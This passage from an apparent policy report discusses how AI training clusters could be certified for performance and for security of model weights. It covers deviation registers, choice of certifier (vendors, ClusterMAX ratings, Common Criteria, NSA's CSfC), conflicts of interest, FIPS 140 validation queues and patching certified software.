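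An operator can make a change that the certificate doesn't cover, but it can't present the cluster as certified for the affected claim until a certifier has approved the new arrangement. The other claims can stay in force, so a change might end a cluster's security certificate but not its performance certificate.

Operators shouldn't have to repeat this procedure for common requests. The design owner can evaluate those in advance and publish its decisions with the design, as the FAA does with its master lists. If the design owner refuses a substitute part, the certifier should be able to review that decision, because an owner that sells the original part has a commercial reason to reject competing ones.

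### Four cases

The B300 SuperPOD design names one NVIDIA transceiver for the servers and no alternative. Under a performance certificate, an operator may use another manufacturer's transceiver if it passes specified tests, because a poor module could overheat or corrupt data and slow the cluster.

The test needs a pass mark and a duration. If the design owner allows at most one wrong bit in 10<sup>15</sup>, and errors occur independently, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the module meets the limit after an error-free run of:

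$$t = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-15} \times 8 \times 10^{11}} \approx 3{,}750 \text{ seconds}$$

The second number in the denominator is the link's speed, 800 gigabits per second. The run takes just over an hour, and the tester should do it in the hottest port where the module might be used. After a few samples pass, the operator can install more of the same model and record each one. If the operator replaces thousands of modules, it should repeat the test of the whole fabric.

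A transceiver also contains firmware, and running for an hour without errors can't show that the firmware is free of malicious code. If the certification is meant to cover attacks by a capable state, a substitute transceiver isn't certified until the certifier has examined its supplier and firmware.

An operator might speed up training by turning off the operating system's protections against processor flaws such as Spectre. For a performance certificate, the operator only has to repeat the performance test with the new setting.

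Whether the change is secure depends on who can run code on the server. If customers share the server through virtual machines, the certificate doesn't cover the change. Even if a tester tried and failed to read another customer's memory, a different attack might succeed. If the server runs only one trusted program, the design owner could permit the change on condition that nobody else's code ever runs there. The register must include that condition, because whoever later adds another program may not know about it.

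If the operator of a single-tenant cluster wants to rent half of it to another company, neither certificate covers the change. The performance tests didn't measure two tenants competing for the same network and storage, and the security analysis assumed that everyone with an account worked for the same organisation.

The operator could ask for an addition to the certificate, like a supplemental type certificate. Testers would load both halves at once and measure each tenant's speed. They would also try to reach one tenant's data from the other's servers through the fabric, the shared storage and the management network, and check that accelerators clear their memory before moving from one tenant to the other. Alternatively, the operator could divide the cluster into two smaller ones with separate switches, storage and management servers. Each might conform to the original design if the design's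 owner has tested that size.

**A new storage system.** The SuperPOD design lets buyers choose storage from several certified partners, so an operator may replace one partner's system with another's after testing it. The operator should measure read and write performance with every server active, start a large training job on all of them, save and restore a full checkpoint, and switch off one storage controller during a run. The start-up test matters because a storage problem like the one in Lablup's cluster may appear only with dozens of servers.

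Storage needs closer attention in a security certificate because every checkpoint contains the model's weights. The certifier would have to check who holds the encryption keys and whether the supplier's staff can log in. If the new storage system sends diagnostic data to its manufacturer, it adds a route out of the protected area. The operator would have to turn that function off and show that the connection is closed. If the supplier refuses to support the system with the function off, the new storage is outside the certificate.

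### When deviations add up

Some modifications are safe separately but dangerous together. *Hazards of Layering Multiple STCs* (Vuong, 2020) describes two fatal accidents of this kind. In one, a Cessna 337 had a kit for short take-offs, wing extensions with fuel tanks, and winglets. The wing developed fatigue cracks and part of it broke off in flight, killing five people. In the other, two people died in a Beech Baron with changes to its wings, engines and propellers. The wing changes included small fins meant to keep the aircraft controllable at lower speeds, and Vuong points to the interaction between the wing and power changes.

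The FAA's *Compatibility of Changes to Type Design Installed on Aircraft* (2016) lists combinations of changes that deserve suspicion. Many involve a shared resource, such as several devices that draw power from the same electrical system. The list also includes any software changes in systems that depend on one another, which would cover most software changes in an AI cluster.

Performance losses are the easiest interaction to predict. Suppose a design owner treats a loss of 1 per cent as too small to matter, and the cluster has to reach 95 per cent of the reference speed. If the cluster starts at 100 per cent and the losses multiply, five such deviations leave it at 95.1 per cent and a sixth lowers it to 94.1 per cent. Operators should therefore keep a running total and compare it with the original result, because every change will look harmless if they compare it only with the speed just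 before it.

Security weaknesses don't add up in this way. An operator might turn off processor mitigations on servers that run one trusted program, which is allowed under the condition above. A year later, a different team installs a supplier's monitoring program on the same servers. This could seem harmless too, because the program has no permission to read the model, but the mitigations that would have helped stop it from reading the model's memory are off. To catch such cases, the operator should check every new deviation against the conditions attached to the old ones.

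Testing every combination of deviations is impractical, because ten deviations form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, not counting groups of three or more. The operator can reduce the work by noting in the register which shared resources each deviation affects, such as power, cooling, the fabric, storage, administrator access and outgoing links. Deviations that affect the same resource need a joint test, but a new rack and a new scheduler setting, for example, probably don't.

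Testers should repeat the full set of tests in these situations:

- The use or basic configuration changes. The FAA recommends a new compatibility assessment when, for example, a cargo aircraft becomes a passenger aircraft.
- The total loss of performance has used up the margin.
- Several deviations affect the same resource, and a joint test of that resource fails or can't reproduce the real load.
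- Nobody can obtain the design data needed to judge how a new deviation will interact with the old ones.
- The register has grown past a limit that the design owner set in advance. Any such number is somewhat arbitrary, but it guards against interactions that nobody thought to look for.

A full retest for a security certificate should include a new analysis of every route to the weights, because performance tests would miss the monitoring program in the example above.

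If many operators need the same deviation, the design owner should include it in the next version. Westinghouse is trying to do this with its AP1000 reactor. In 2026 it applied to renew the reactor's certification for 40 years and to update the certified design to match the Vogtle units as built. Future owners could then copy those units without requesting the same changes again. The owner of a cluster design could build and test a version that includes the most common deviations, and operators who adopted it could start with an empty deviation register.

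## Choosing who certifies and how

Under the procedure for deviations, a certifier makes several decisions and must be able to refuse a change that the operator or the design owner wants. The certifier could be the vendor that owns the design, a commercial company that rates clusters, a laboratory accredited under a public scheme, or a government body.

| | Vendor | Commercial rater | Accredited laboratory | Government body |
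|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete for its own products, limited for other makers' parts | Whatever the operator lends it, often for a few days | The product and the documents that the scheme requires | Can demand access by law or contract; may hold secret information about attackers |
| Technical skill | Highest on its own products | Broad, from testing many clusters | Strong on products with published tests, weaker on whole clusters | Strong on attacks and encryption, weaker on running AI clusters |
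| Conflict of interest | Sells the parts and may own shares in the operator | Sells research to the same industry | The manufacturer usually chooses and pays it | May want the cluster for its own projects |
| Speed | Usually the fastest | About three months for a round of ratings | Three to six months for a product | Months, and longer if the cluster deviates from the design |
| Liability | Its support contract, which may disclaim everything else | Mostly its reputation | Its contract and its accreditation | Mostly political, since courts seldom award damages |

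Who certifies a design, and how, matters most for security claims, because a lenient security certificate could go unchallenged for years. Buyers who complain will expose a vendor that certifies slow clusters.

### Vendors that certify their own customers

NVIDIA awards Exemplar Cloud status to cloud companies that buy its chips, and its DSX Ready programme relies on tests that suppliers run themselves. NVIDIA also finances some of the companies it certifies. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reports that NVIDIA invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and announced another $2 billion for Nebius, both of which rent out NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA can also buy computing capacity that CoreWeave hasn't sold to others, under a separate $6.3 billion agreement. NVIDIA could therefore lose money as a supplier and as a shareholder if it refused CoreWeave a certificate.

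NVIDIA also has a reason to be strict, because customers who rent a slow cluster may blame its chips. This is a fair argument for trusting a performance certificate, but it is less convincing for security, because customers can't easily check whether a cluster is as secure as promised.

A vendor may list a company as a partner without checking its security. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) found that some companies on AMD's list of cloud partners lacked even a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, which come from basic outside audits of how a company protects data. AMD said it was investigating.

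### ClusterMAX, a commercial rating

Patel and his colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that has rated GPU clouds since March 2025. The second edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), covered 84 providers, up from 26. It used ten criteria: security, lifecycle (such as how easily a customer can start and expand a cluster), orchestration, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability.

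SemiAnalysis interviewed more than 140 customers and tested clusters for about five days each. Some of its tests take less than a minute. One is installing PyTorch, which took about 3.2 seconds on the best clusters, 8.5 on a typical one and 41.2 on one of the worst. This test is crude, but it can reveal a poor internet connection or slow local drives. Other tests run NCCL and train a model across several nodes.

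Five days is too short to measure reliability, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge. The largest clusters SemiAnalysis used for its first edition had 1,024 GPUs. At the lower of Meta's two failure rates, a cluster of that size would have only one or two interruptions in five days.

The ratings are also relative. The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), reviewed 77 providers and gave 19 a medal (Platinum, Gold, Silver or Bronze), compared with 37 in the second edition. Crusoe fell from Gold to Bronze and Microsoft's Azure from Gold to Silver, while Nebius joined CoreWeave at Platinum. A provider can drop a grade because its competitors improved or SemiAnalysis raised its standards, even if its own clusters stayed the same. Relative ratings help a buyer choosing between clouds today, but a certificate has to state a fixed requirement so that it means the same thing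 a year later.

SemiAnalysis sent its criteria to providers on 6 August 2025 and stopped testing on 15 September. Some providers installed Slurm for the first time about a week before handing over a cluster, and others hurried to fix serious security flaws that SemiAnalysis had just told them about. The notice evidently improved the clusters, but it also means the tests may have measured what a provider could prepare in 40 days rather than what its customers normally got. SemiAnalysis tried to correct for this by asking customers about the service they received and marking down providers that handed over their clusters late.

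A commercial rater is freer than a vendor to give bad grades, and most providers in the latest edition received no medal. Patel and colleagues stated that no client's payments depended on the ratings. But SemiAnalysis also sells price data and cost models for this market, and a high rating is worth money to a provider. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) estimate in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* that the total cost of a large training job is 5 to 15 per cent lower with a Gold provider than with a Silver one at the same GPU price. CoreWeave advertised its latest Platinum rating in a press release that quotes SemiAnalysis's founder praising the company.

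The ratings are not fully independent of NVIDIA either. In the second edition, the "partnerships" criteria included investment by NVIDIA or AMD and Exemplar Cloud status, so the rating partly repeated NVIDIA's own judgement. NVIDIA has backed both current Platinum providers, though it may simply have chosen capable companies. A certifier should still leave such criteria out, because they don't directly measure the cluster.

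ClusterMAX is weak evidence for a strong security claim. The second edition's criteria cover whether a provider has passed a basic outside audit, separates its tenants' networks and keeps its firmware up to date, but SemiAnalysis doesn't directly test the building. Large customers still make their own checks. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, said he had found only one specialist GPU cloud with strong enough safeguards to consider for his customers' work.

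### Laboratories under a public scheme

In a public scheme, a government body writes the requirements and commercial laboratories do the testing. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, works this way. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs, publishes a "protection profile" of requirements and tests for each type of product. A manufacturer takes its product to an independent laboratory, and NIAP reviews the results before issuing a certificate. The NSA says an evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180.

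This approach can handle many products. NIAP certified 74 in 2022, according to NSA's *2022 Year in Review* (2022). NSA also describes a recognition agreement among about 30 nations that lets a manufacturer test a product once and sell it in several countries. Such laboratories could test an AI cluster's encryptors, switches and perhaps its management controllers. No profile appears to exist for a whole cluster, so somebody would have to write one before a laboratory could test against it.

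A public scheme also needs enough assessors. The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification requires many contractors to pass an outside audit every three years. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports that 103 organisations could carry out these audits, and quotes an estimate that about 1 per cent of the 100,000 firms that needed a certificate had one. Auditing all these firms every three years would require each organisation to complete more than 300 audits a year. In July the Pentagon paused the next phase of the requirement, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

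There are far fewer frontier AI clusters than defence contractors, so a certification scheme for clusters would need only a handful of teams. But it would be difficult to find people who understand both large training systems and the methods of a capable attacker, since AI developers and intelligence agencies also want to hire them.

### Approving the design and approving the site

US federal agencies already have a way to avoid repeating the whole analysis at every site. Before an agency uses a computer system, a senior manager, the authorizing official, has to accept the risk of running it. NIST's guide to this process, SP 800-37, allows a type authorization, in which the official makes one decision, based on one set of documents, for a common version of a system. The agency can then install identical copies at several sites, as long as each site matches the kind of environment the decision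 specifies. The host site remains responsible for whatever the common documents leave to it, such as guards and local settings.

For an AI cluster, the work might divide as follows:

| Subject | What the design approval covers | What each site must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chosen models and how they connect | That it has those models, with a register of serial numbers |
| Firmware and software | Analysis of the approved versions and settings | Attestation reports that match the reference values |
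| Outgoing links | The rate limiter and the rule that there is no other exit | A trace of every cable that crosses the boundary |
| Building | The required walls, power and cooling | An inspection, and a test at full load |
| Staff | Which jobs need vetting, and who may enter alone | Records for the people who work there |
| Performance | The reference speed | A test of that particular cluster |

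Approving a cluster design once and then checking each copy can save a lot of work. If approval took 2,000 hours, roughly what VCE spent on testing a major Vblock release, and each check took 200, ten sites would need 4,000 hours, compared with 22,000 if every site needed its own approval as well as a check.

A type authorization applies only to identical copies, and many cluster designs give buyers too many options for their clusters to be identical. For example, buyers could build 12 different clusters from a design that offers two storage networks, three storage suppliers and two racks. The certifier would have to analyse each combination or show that some choices, such as the rack, can't affect the claim.

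### Commercial Solutions for Classified

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme (CSfC) is the closest precedent for certifying designs built from commercial parts. It lets US agencies protect classified data with commercial products instead of equipment made for the government. Most of its designs use two independent layers of encryption, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The SL5 draft applies the same idea to links between sites.

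NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook* and its related guidance describe the process:

1. NSA publishes designs, which it calls capability packages. There are four, covering mobile devices, wireless networks on a campus, links between sites, and stored data. They specify the layout and the settings but not the brands.
2. Manufacturers apply to have their products listed. A product first has to pass a NIAP evaluation and have its encryption validated under FIPS 140. The manufacturer then signs an agreement with NSA that commits it to fix security flaws promptly.
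3. An agency chooses a design and picks products from the list. It can hire an integrator that NSA has vetted. NSA urges agencies to make contact before they buy equipment or finalise their plans.
4. The agency builds and tests the system. Its authorizing official confirms that the compliance checklist is accurate and signs a form accepting the risk.
5. NSA reviews the checklist, network diagrams, test results and other documents. If the system departs from the design, a review board and a technical council examine the deviation before NSA decides whether to approve it.
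6. NSA sends a letter acknowledging the registration, usually for one year. To renew it, the agency has to meet the latest version of the design and replace any products that NSA has removed from the list.

NSA accepts the risk that remains in the published design, while the agency's authorizing official must ensure that the installed system follows it. According to the briefing NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, the official considers the registration letter alongside other items, including acceptance tests, patching and user training, before putting the system into use. NSA's letter therefore works much like a design approval, and the official's decision much like a site approval.

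CSfC is stricter about deviations than the nuclear rules, because an agency has to get NSA's approval for any requirement it doesn't meet. NSA's *Solution Registration* warns that deviations slow registration because staff have to work out whether the added risk is tolerable. NSA reduces the number of deviation requests by giving some requirements a minimum version and a better one, and letting a system comply with either.

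NSA has also relaxed its rule that the two layers must come from different manufacturers. One company can now supply both if it documents how the layers differ in encryption hardware, code, software libraries and development teams. NSA still accepts the use of two manufacturers as sufficient evidence of independence, but their products could share components. The owner of a cluster design could check for this by asking for the documentation in every case.

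### Uptake, time and cost

Public figures on CSfC are few and old. Davis, a manager at the equipment maker Curtiss-Wright, quotes NSA data in *Is the CSfC Program Growing?* (2020) showing that the number of approved systems rose from 20 in February 2019 to 51 a year later. Davis calls this a 255 per cent increase, but it is 155 per cent. Another 45 systems were in process on both dates. Davis dates the programme to 2014, so 51 is a modest total for about six years, especially as national policy requires agencies to register these systems.

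NSA wants agencies to be able to put a system into use in "months, not years", but it gives no standard time for a registration. Getting a product listed can take most of a year. Shift5 (2026), which makes software for military vehicles and aircraft, received its NIAP certificate in November 2025 and announced its CSfC listing seven months later, in June 2026. If that interval is typical and the laboratory needs another three to six months, a new product would take 10 to 13 months to be listed.

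NSA doesn't charge for its oversight, but manufacturers pay for laboratory tests and agencies prepare the documents. Neither NSA nor its customers appear to have published the total cost of a typical registration. NSA's leaflet *Commercial Solutions for Classified Program (CSfC)* describes the assessment of deviations as "costly" but gives no figure.

An AI cluster would be harder to certify in this way. The CSfC designs protect data while it travels over a network or while a device is switched off or locked. None of them covers data in use, but accelerators have to decrypt a model's weights to run it. NSA also bases its review on documents and doesn't mention visiting the site. A document review may be enough for a pair of encryptors, but a correct diagram is weak evidence that a cluster's thousands of cables are connected properly.

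A scheme for clusters could keep the published designs, the approved lists and the annual renewal, and add an inspection. The design owner would build and test the first cluster. Laboratories would test the sensitive parts, and a government body would decide whether the design can resist the named attacker. An inspector who works for neither the operator nor the vendor would then check each site. For a performance certificate, a commercial rater could do the whole job, as long as it used fixed pass marks.

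### What the certificate and its file should contain

A certificate should be short enough for a buyer to read and precise enough that an inspector could prove it wrong. The example below is for an imaginary training cluster.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker who controls servers remotely, but can't enter the building, cannot copy the weights of a model of at least one trillion parameters within two years |
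| Use and size | Training by one tenant, on up to 576 servers at a named address |
| Exclusions | Physical attacks, dishonest staff, theft of research ideas |
| Design | Name, version, date and digest of the frozen document |
| Equipment | Number of servers, and a digest of the register of serial numbers and chip identities |
| Software | Digest of the list of versions, settings and reference values |
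| Test results | In 24 hours of attempts by every known route, 0.6 gigabytes left the enclave; the limit is 0.7 |
| Deviations | Two, each with its conditions |
| Expiry | One year after the site inspection, or earlier if the use or the tenant changes |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An undeclared change, a false record, a refused inspection, an unexplained attestation failure, or a newly discovered flaw that makes the claim untrue |
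| Signatures | The certifier of the design, the inspector of the site and the operator |

The file supporting the certificate holds the evidence, including the complete parts register, network diagrams, raw test logs, attestation reports and the reasons for each deviation. It should also record failed and abandoned tests, because a cluster that passed on its ninth attempt is less trustworthy than one that passed on its first, and a certificate that gives only the final result would not distinguish them.

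Much of this file would help an attacker, so the certifier can't publish it. The digests let the certifier keep the file secret and still prove later that nobody has altered it. The certifier should add random data to the file before calculating each digest. Otherwise an attacker could guess a list of software versions, calculate its digest and see whether it matched.

Buyers also need to know whether a certificate is still valid, and they can't learn this from a printed copy. The certifier should keep a public register that marks each certificate as valid, suspended, expired or withdrawn. If an inspector finds an unexplained mismatch, the certifier can suspend the certificate the same day, without first proving that anyone did anything wrong.

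### Capture and weak incentives

A certifier can become too close to the companies it checks. If operators choose and pay their own inspectors, an inspector who fails too many clusters will lose business to a more lenient one. The scheme can reduce this pressure by charging every operator a fixed fee and assigning the inspectors. Operators might object that assigned inspectors don't know their systems, but the design documents should give competent inspectors most of the information they need.

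A second team can also repeat some of the inspections without warning. If it repeats one inspection in ten at random, it has an 88 per cent chance of rechecking at least one of 20 clusters that an inspector wrongly passed. If the inspector wrongly passed only five, the chance is 41 per cent. There are so few frontier clusters that the second team should repeat a much larger share of their inspections, perhaps half.

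Vendors understand their products better than anyone else, but they can supply test results and explain failures without making the final decision. A vendor that does sign certificates should disclose its investments in the operator. It should also publish the number of applicants it has refused, because a programme that has never refused anyone is probably a marketing scheme.

Operators have a conflict of interest when they approve themselves. In CSfC, the authorizing official works for the agency that wants the system, but the data at risk generally belongs to the government too. The SL5 draft lets companies approve themselves, which is a weaker safeguard because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company.

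Government certifiers have conflicts of interest too. The NSA both protects American systems and collects foreign intelligence, so a foreign buyer might suspect that it would conceal a flaw it could exploit. Publishing the requirements and using laboratories in several countries would somewhat reassure allies, but rival states would probably insist on sending their own inspectors.

A certifier would face the most pressure when it had to withdraw a certificate. A flaw in a widely copied design could invalidate twenty certificates at once and interrupt training runs worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Making the certifier financially liable would help only a little, since few organisations could pay for the loss of a frontier model. The scheme's rules should therefore specify in advance which findings lead to automatic suspension, so that no official has to make that choice under pressure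 from an operator.

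## Keeping the software certified while it is patched

A certificate that names exact software versions is out of date as soon as a supplier publishes a fix. The operator must then choose between installing an uncertified fix and keeping a flaw that attackers may already know about. How often this happens depends on how often the software changes and how long a retest takes.

### How often the software changes

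NVIDIA publishes its data-centre GPU drivers in branches, each a series of releases built on one main version. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* gives these intervals:

| Branch | New branch | Bug and security fixes | Length of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature | At least every three months | None promised | None promised |
| Production | About every six months | Quarterly | One year |
| Long-term support | At least once per generation of hardware | Quarterly | Three years |

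NVIDIA calls this schedule general guidance and may change it. Updates are more frequent across all branches, including those for gamers, and average two a month according to Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Updates*. The CUDA toolkit, the collective library, PyTorch and inference servers such as vLLM each have their own schedule. Inference servers tend to change fastest because a new model may need new code.

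Certified products still need fixes. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of products certified under Common Criteria, found that 59 per cent of the publicly known flaws in these products were disclosed after certification.

### What old software costs in speed

Updates also make the same hardware faster. In the server test of MLPerf Inference, a rack of GB300 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 achieved 2.77 times the throughput per GPU that the same hardware had achieved six months earlier, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* attributes the gain to software alone. For example, engineers combined small operations into larger ones and ran the two phases of answering a request separately.

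Other reported gains are larger but harder to interpret. IT-Online reports NVIDIA's claim of a gain of up to five times in four months on GB200 systems, for work that needs quick answers. A June 2026 headline in SemiAnalysis' *Articles* reports a hundredfold improvement for DeepSeek V4 in 26 days, starting around the model's release. Software for a new model is often barely tuned, so an established model is unlikely to improve that much.

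SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called InferenceX that repeats its tests continuously, because results soon go out of date. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes running it on hundreds of chips with several popular inference servers. SemiAnalysis also warns that companies often enter other benchmarks with software built specially for the test. Some of the MLPerf gain may therefore not reach ordinary users.

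Suppose, however, that the whole gain is real and arrived steadily over 182 days. A cluster with frozen software would then fall to 95 per cent of an updated cluster's speed, the pass mark for Exemplar Cloud, after:

$$t = 182 \times \frac{\ln(1/0.95)}{\ln 2.77} \approx 9 \text{ days}$$

The frozen cluster wouldn't have slowed down. A performance certificate should therefore compare clusters that run the same versions, and then it can stay true for years. But a newly discovered flaw can suddenly make a security certificate false, even if nobody has changed the cluster.

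### Why vendors test bundles

If a design has eight software components and allows three versions of each, the number of possible combinations is:

$$3^8 = 6{,}561$$

Eight components with three versions each can be combined in 6,561 ways. Testing every combination would take 18 years at one day each, and a fourth version of just one component would add 2,187 more combinations. Vendors therefore choose one version of each component and test them together as a bundle.

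Testing a bundle still takes time. If updates arrive every $T$ days and revalidation takes $V$ days, the certified version is the latest one for this share of the time:

$$1 - \frac{V}{T}$$

If $V$ is at least as long as $T$, the share is zero, because a newer update always arrives before the certifier finishes with the last one.

| Time between updates | 21 days to revalidate | 5 days to revalidate |
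|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 0% | 67% |
| 30 days | 30% | 83% |
| 90 days | 77% | 94% |

These figures hold only if testing starts on the day of release and every update passes the first time. If a five-day test fails and the certifier has to repeat it, the share for monthly updates falls from 83 to 67 per cent.

$T$ also has to be the time between changes to any component on the list. If each of the eight components had a monthly update and the releases were evenly spaced, something would change every 3.75 days, and even a five-day test would never finish before the next change. Real releases are irregular, so it occasionally would. Collecting the updates into a monthly bundle brings $T$ back to 30 days, but a fix then waits an average of 15 days for the next bundle before testing starts. That delay is tolerable for a faster library, but possibly not for a security fix.

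### The queue for FIPS 140

US federal agencies have faced this problem for years. They must encrypt data with modules (software or chips) that NIST has validated under FIPS 140. As under Common Criteria, an accredited laboratory tests each module. NIST and its Canadian partner then review the results, and the certificate covers only the version tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) confirms that a patched version is no longer validated, but strongly recommends patching anyway and then applying for a fast review.

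For new modules submitted under the current standard, FIPS 140-3, the government's part of the review took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. NIST had accepted such modules since 2022 but had validated only 19.

In 2024 NIST introduced interim validation, which relied more on the laboratories' work and less on NIST's own checks. Interim certificates last two years instead of five. atsec, one of the laboratories, acknowledges in *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* that they offer "reduced assurance" but describes the queue as much improved. In a presentation for another laboratory, Lawlor (2025) disagreed that interim validation had shortened waits significantly. Lawlor estimated that the programme had about 15 staff, and counted 236 modules in process and a total of seven validations in August and September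 2025. At that rate, validating the modules already in process would have taken more than five years.

The queue has since shrunk. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) showed 295 modules in process in late June 2026, and NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 on 30 November. Of the 13 modules publicly listed as waiting for a review, nine had started waiting since late October.

Even with a shorter queue, the whole process can still take months. An Amazon security module spent at least 377 days on NIST's list, including 329 waiting for its review to begin and 48 in review and the exchange of comments (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 and expected validation by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). On 30 November, 195 days later, the list still showed it at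 the comment stage.

Software developers can't wait that long. Geomys, which works on encryption for the programming language Go, reported that Go had shipped its next encryption module while an earlier one was still in review.

### How the rules changed

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, had to reconcile the requirements for validated encryption and prompt patching. Its *Strengthening the use of cryptography to secure federal cloud systems* (2024) acknowledges that a provider may need to patch a flaw before anyone can fully test and revalidate the software.

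FedRAMP (2025) then adopted a policy of generally preferring a patched module to a validated one with known flaws. Providers can follow an "update stream", which contains the latest fixes whether or not NIST has validated them. They need to keep evidence that each new major version went to NIST for validation within six months of its release. The policy allows exceptions. For example, the validated version may be safer if a provider has already blocked attacks on a known flaw by other means.

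The reform soon affected what suppliers offered. In August 2025 Bouncy Castle (2025), which publishes a widely used encryption library, began providing patches for its validated modules as long as their encryption functions stayed the same. FedRAMP's current rules, in *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026), still accept update streams, but a note added in October 2026 excludes new algorithms because nobody has validated them.

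NIST is also trying to shorten the review itself. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026), in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, write that the program has struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. They describe a system in which laboratories submit evidence as structured data. According to an earlier status report by Celi and colleagues, a trial server determines which tests apply to a module, lists any missing evidence for the laboratory, and issues a certificate when the submission is complete. The first phase covers software modules at the standard's lowest security level. Checking that evidence is complete is much easier than checking that it is correct, so people will probably still have to read source code and judge unusual designs.

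### When a Red Hat certification ends

Red Hat certifies other companies' servers to run its operating system, Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Most patches don't invalidate a certification. According to Red Hat's *Hardware certification policies*, a certification covers one major version of the operating system on one type of processor. It stays valid through later minor releases, but not into the next major version.

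A certification ends when Red Hat stops supporting the version it covers, the manufacturer leaves the programme, or a change to the server requires recertification. A change to the hardware, BIOS or firmware requires recertification only if it would have changed the original test plan, as adding a new network controller would. The manufacturer then applies for a supplemental certification to cover the change.

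Manufacturers can also reuse a component's test results for similar servers if they have their own quality checks. But on ARM processors, Red Hat offers an optional kernel that handles memory in larger blocks, and a manufacturer has to test a server separately with each kernel.

These rules are adequate for a promise of support because Red Hat can repair whatever a minor release breaks. It also requires manufacturers to supply sample hardware so that its engineers can reproduce faults. The test for recertification is too lenient for a security claim. New firmware for a management controller might leave Red Hat's test plan unchanged but let the supplier log in remotely. A certifier should ask the same security questions about an update as about any other deviation.

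### Separating requirements from versions

A cluster's certificate could have two layers. The upper layer would contain the claim and the lasting requirements, such as a hardware cap on the only outgoing link. The lower layer would be the software bill of materials, including the firmware version of the device that enforces the cap. NVIDIA's *Deployment Detail Checklist* divides its material on confidential computing similarly. The architecture document states the design requirements, and product guides supply the commands and version-specific steps.

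With two layers, a certifier could approve a new version list in days, without inspecting the building again. The certifier would have to sign each list and notice when an update affects both layers. For example, if new firmware let administrators raise the cap over the network, the requirement would no longer hold even though the version list was accurate.

The version list should be a tested bundle, but its parts can be updated at different rates. NAND Research attributes the MLPerf gains mainly to NVIDIA's inference software. A design owner could therefore keep the driver on a production or long-term branch, with quarterly fixes, and update the inference server more often. This works only while the new server supports the old driver. It also saves the certifier little security work, because the inference server handles the decrypted model.

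Red Hat layers its certificates differently. A server first passes the tests for the basic operating system and can then earn additional certificates. The extra test for the AI version of the operating system runs vLLM on the accelerators. A cluster design could likewise have a base certificate for the hardware and operating system, with separate ones for training and inference. Changing the inference server software would then not affect the training certificate.

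### Retesting only what changed

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* defines twelve kinds of submission, from a full validation to a correction of the manufacturer's contact details. If a change doesn't affect security, the laboratory identifies which of the original requirements the change could affect and repeats only the tests for those requirements. If the manufacturer wants to add another operating system, the laboratory runs the full set of regression tests, which check that existing functions still work.

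The manual has two safeguards that a cluster scheme could copy. The laboratory must confirm that the new version contains no other changes, including accidental ones. If it doesn't retest a version or configuration, it must also justify the omission or remove that entry from the certificate.

For an AI cluster, the design owner could publish a table such as this one, which is only illustrative:

| Update | Tests to repeat | Tests to skip |
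|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | One server, pairs of servers, attestation, a short training run | Cable tracing, cooling |
| Collective library | Whole fabric, full workload | Cooling, building access |
| Management controller firmware | Remote access, separation of networks, restarting a rack | Long training runs |
| Inference server | Speed and delay, attempts to send data out | Backup power |

Predicting what a change could affect is difficult. On one of NVIDIA's partner clusters, a file missing from a container made communication two to four times slower. Anyone choosing tests for a container update would probably not have tested the network. The design owner should therefore require a short run of the full workload after every update, even one that looks harmless.

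### Emergency patches

An operator can't wait for a monthly bundle if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The certificate could let the operator install a fix immediately if the flaw is public, the supplier has signed the fix, and the fix adds no new functions. The operator would try the fix on one server first and tell the certifier the same day. The public register would then show the certificate as provisional until the cluster passed a retest. If the cluster hadn't passed within, say, 14 days, the certifier would suspend the certificate.

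Attestation complicates patching, because a patched server couldn't load the model until someone approved new reference values. Staff under pressure might be tempted to turn the attestation check off. The design should include a rehearsed procedure in which two people from different teams approve the new values while the check stays on.

A fast route for patches can also help an attacker. An attacker who stole a supplier's signing key could publish a malicious update and label it urgent. A capable state might well try this against a cluster that is otherwise hard to enter. The operator therefore has to ask whether attackers can reach the flaw. If it is in a service open to the internet, patching before testing is almost certainly right. In an enclave with no outside connection, an attacker would often need to be inside already, so delaying the patch a few days to test it may be the smaller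 risk.

### Testing on a copy of the cluster

An operator can shorten revalidation by keeping a small copy of the cluster where software automatically installs each update and runs the tests. For a cluster of 576 servers, a copy with 16 would add 2.8 per cent more servers, and a full scalable unit of 72 would add 12.5 per cent. The larger copy would be more likely to reveal faults like Lablup's storage problem, which appeared only with dozens of servers. Between tests, the operator can use the copy for ordinary work.

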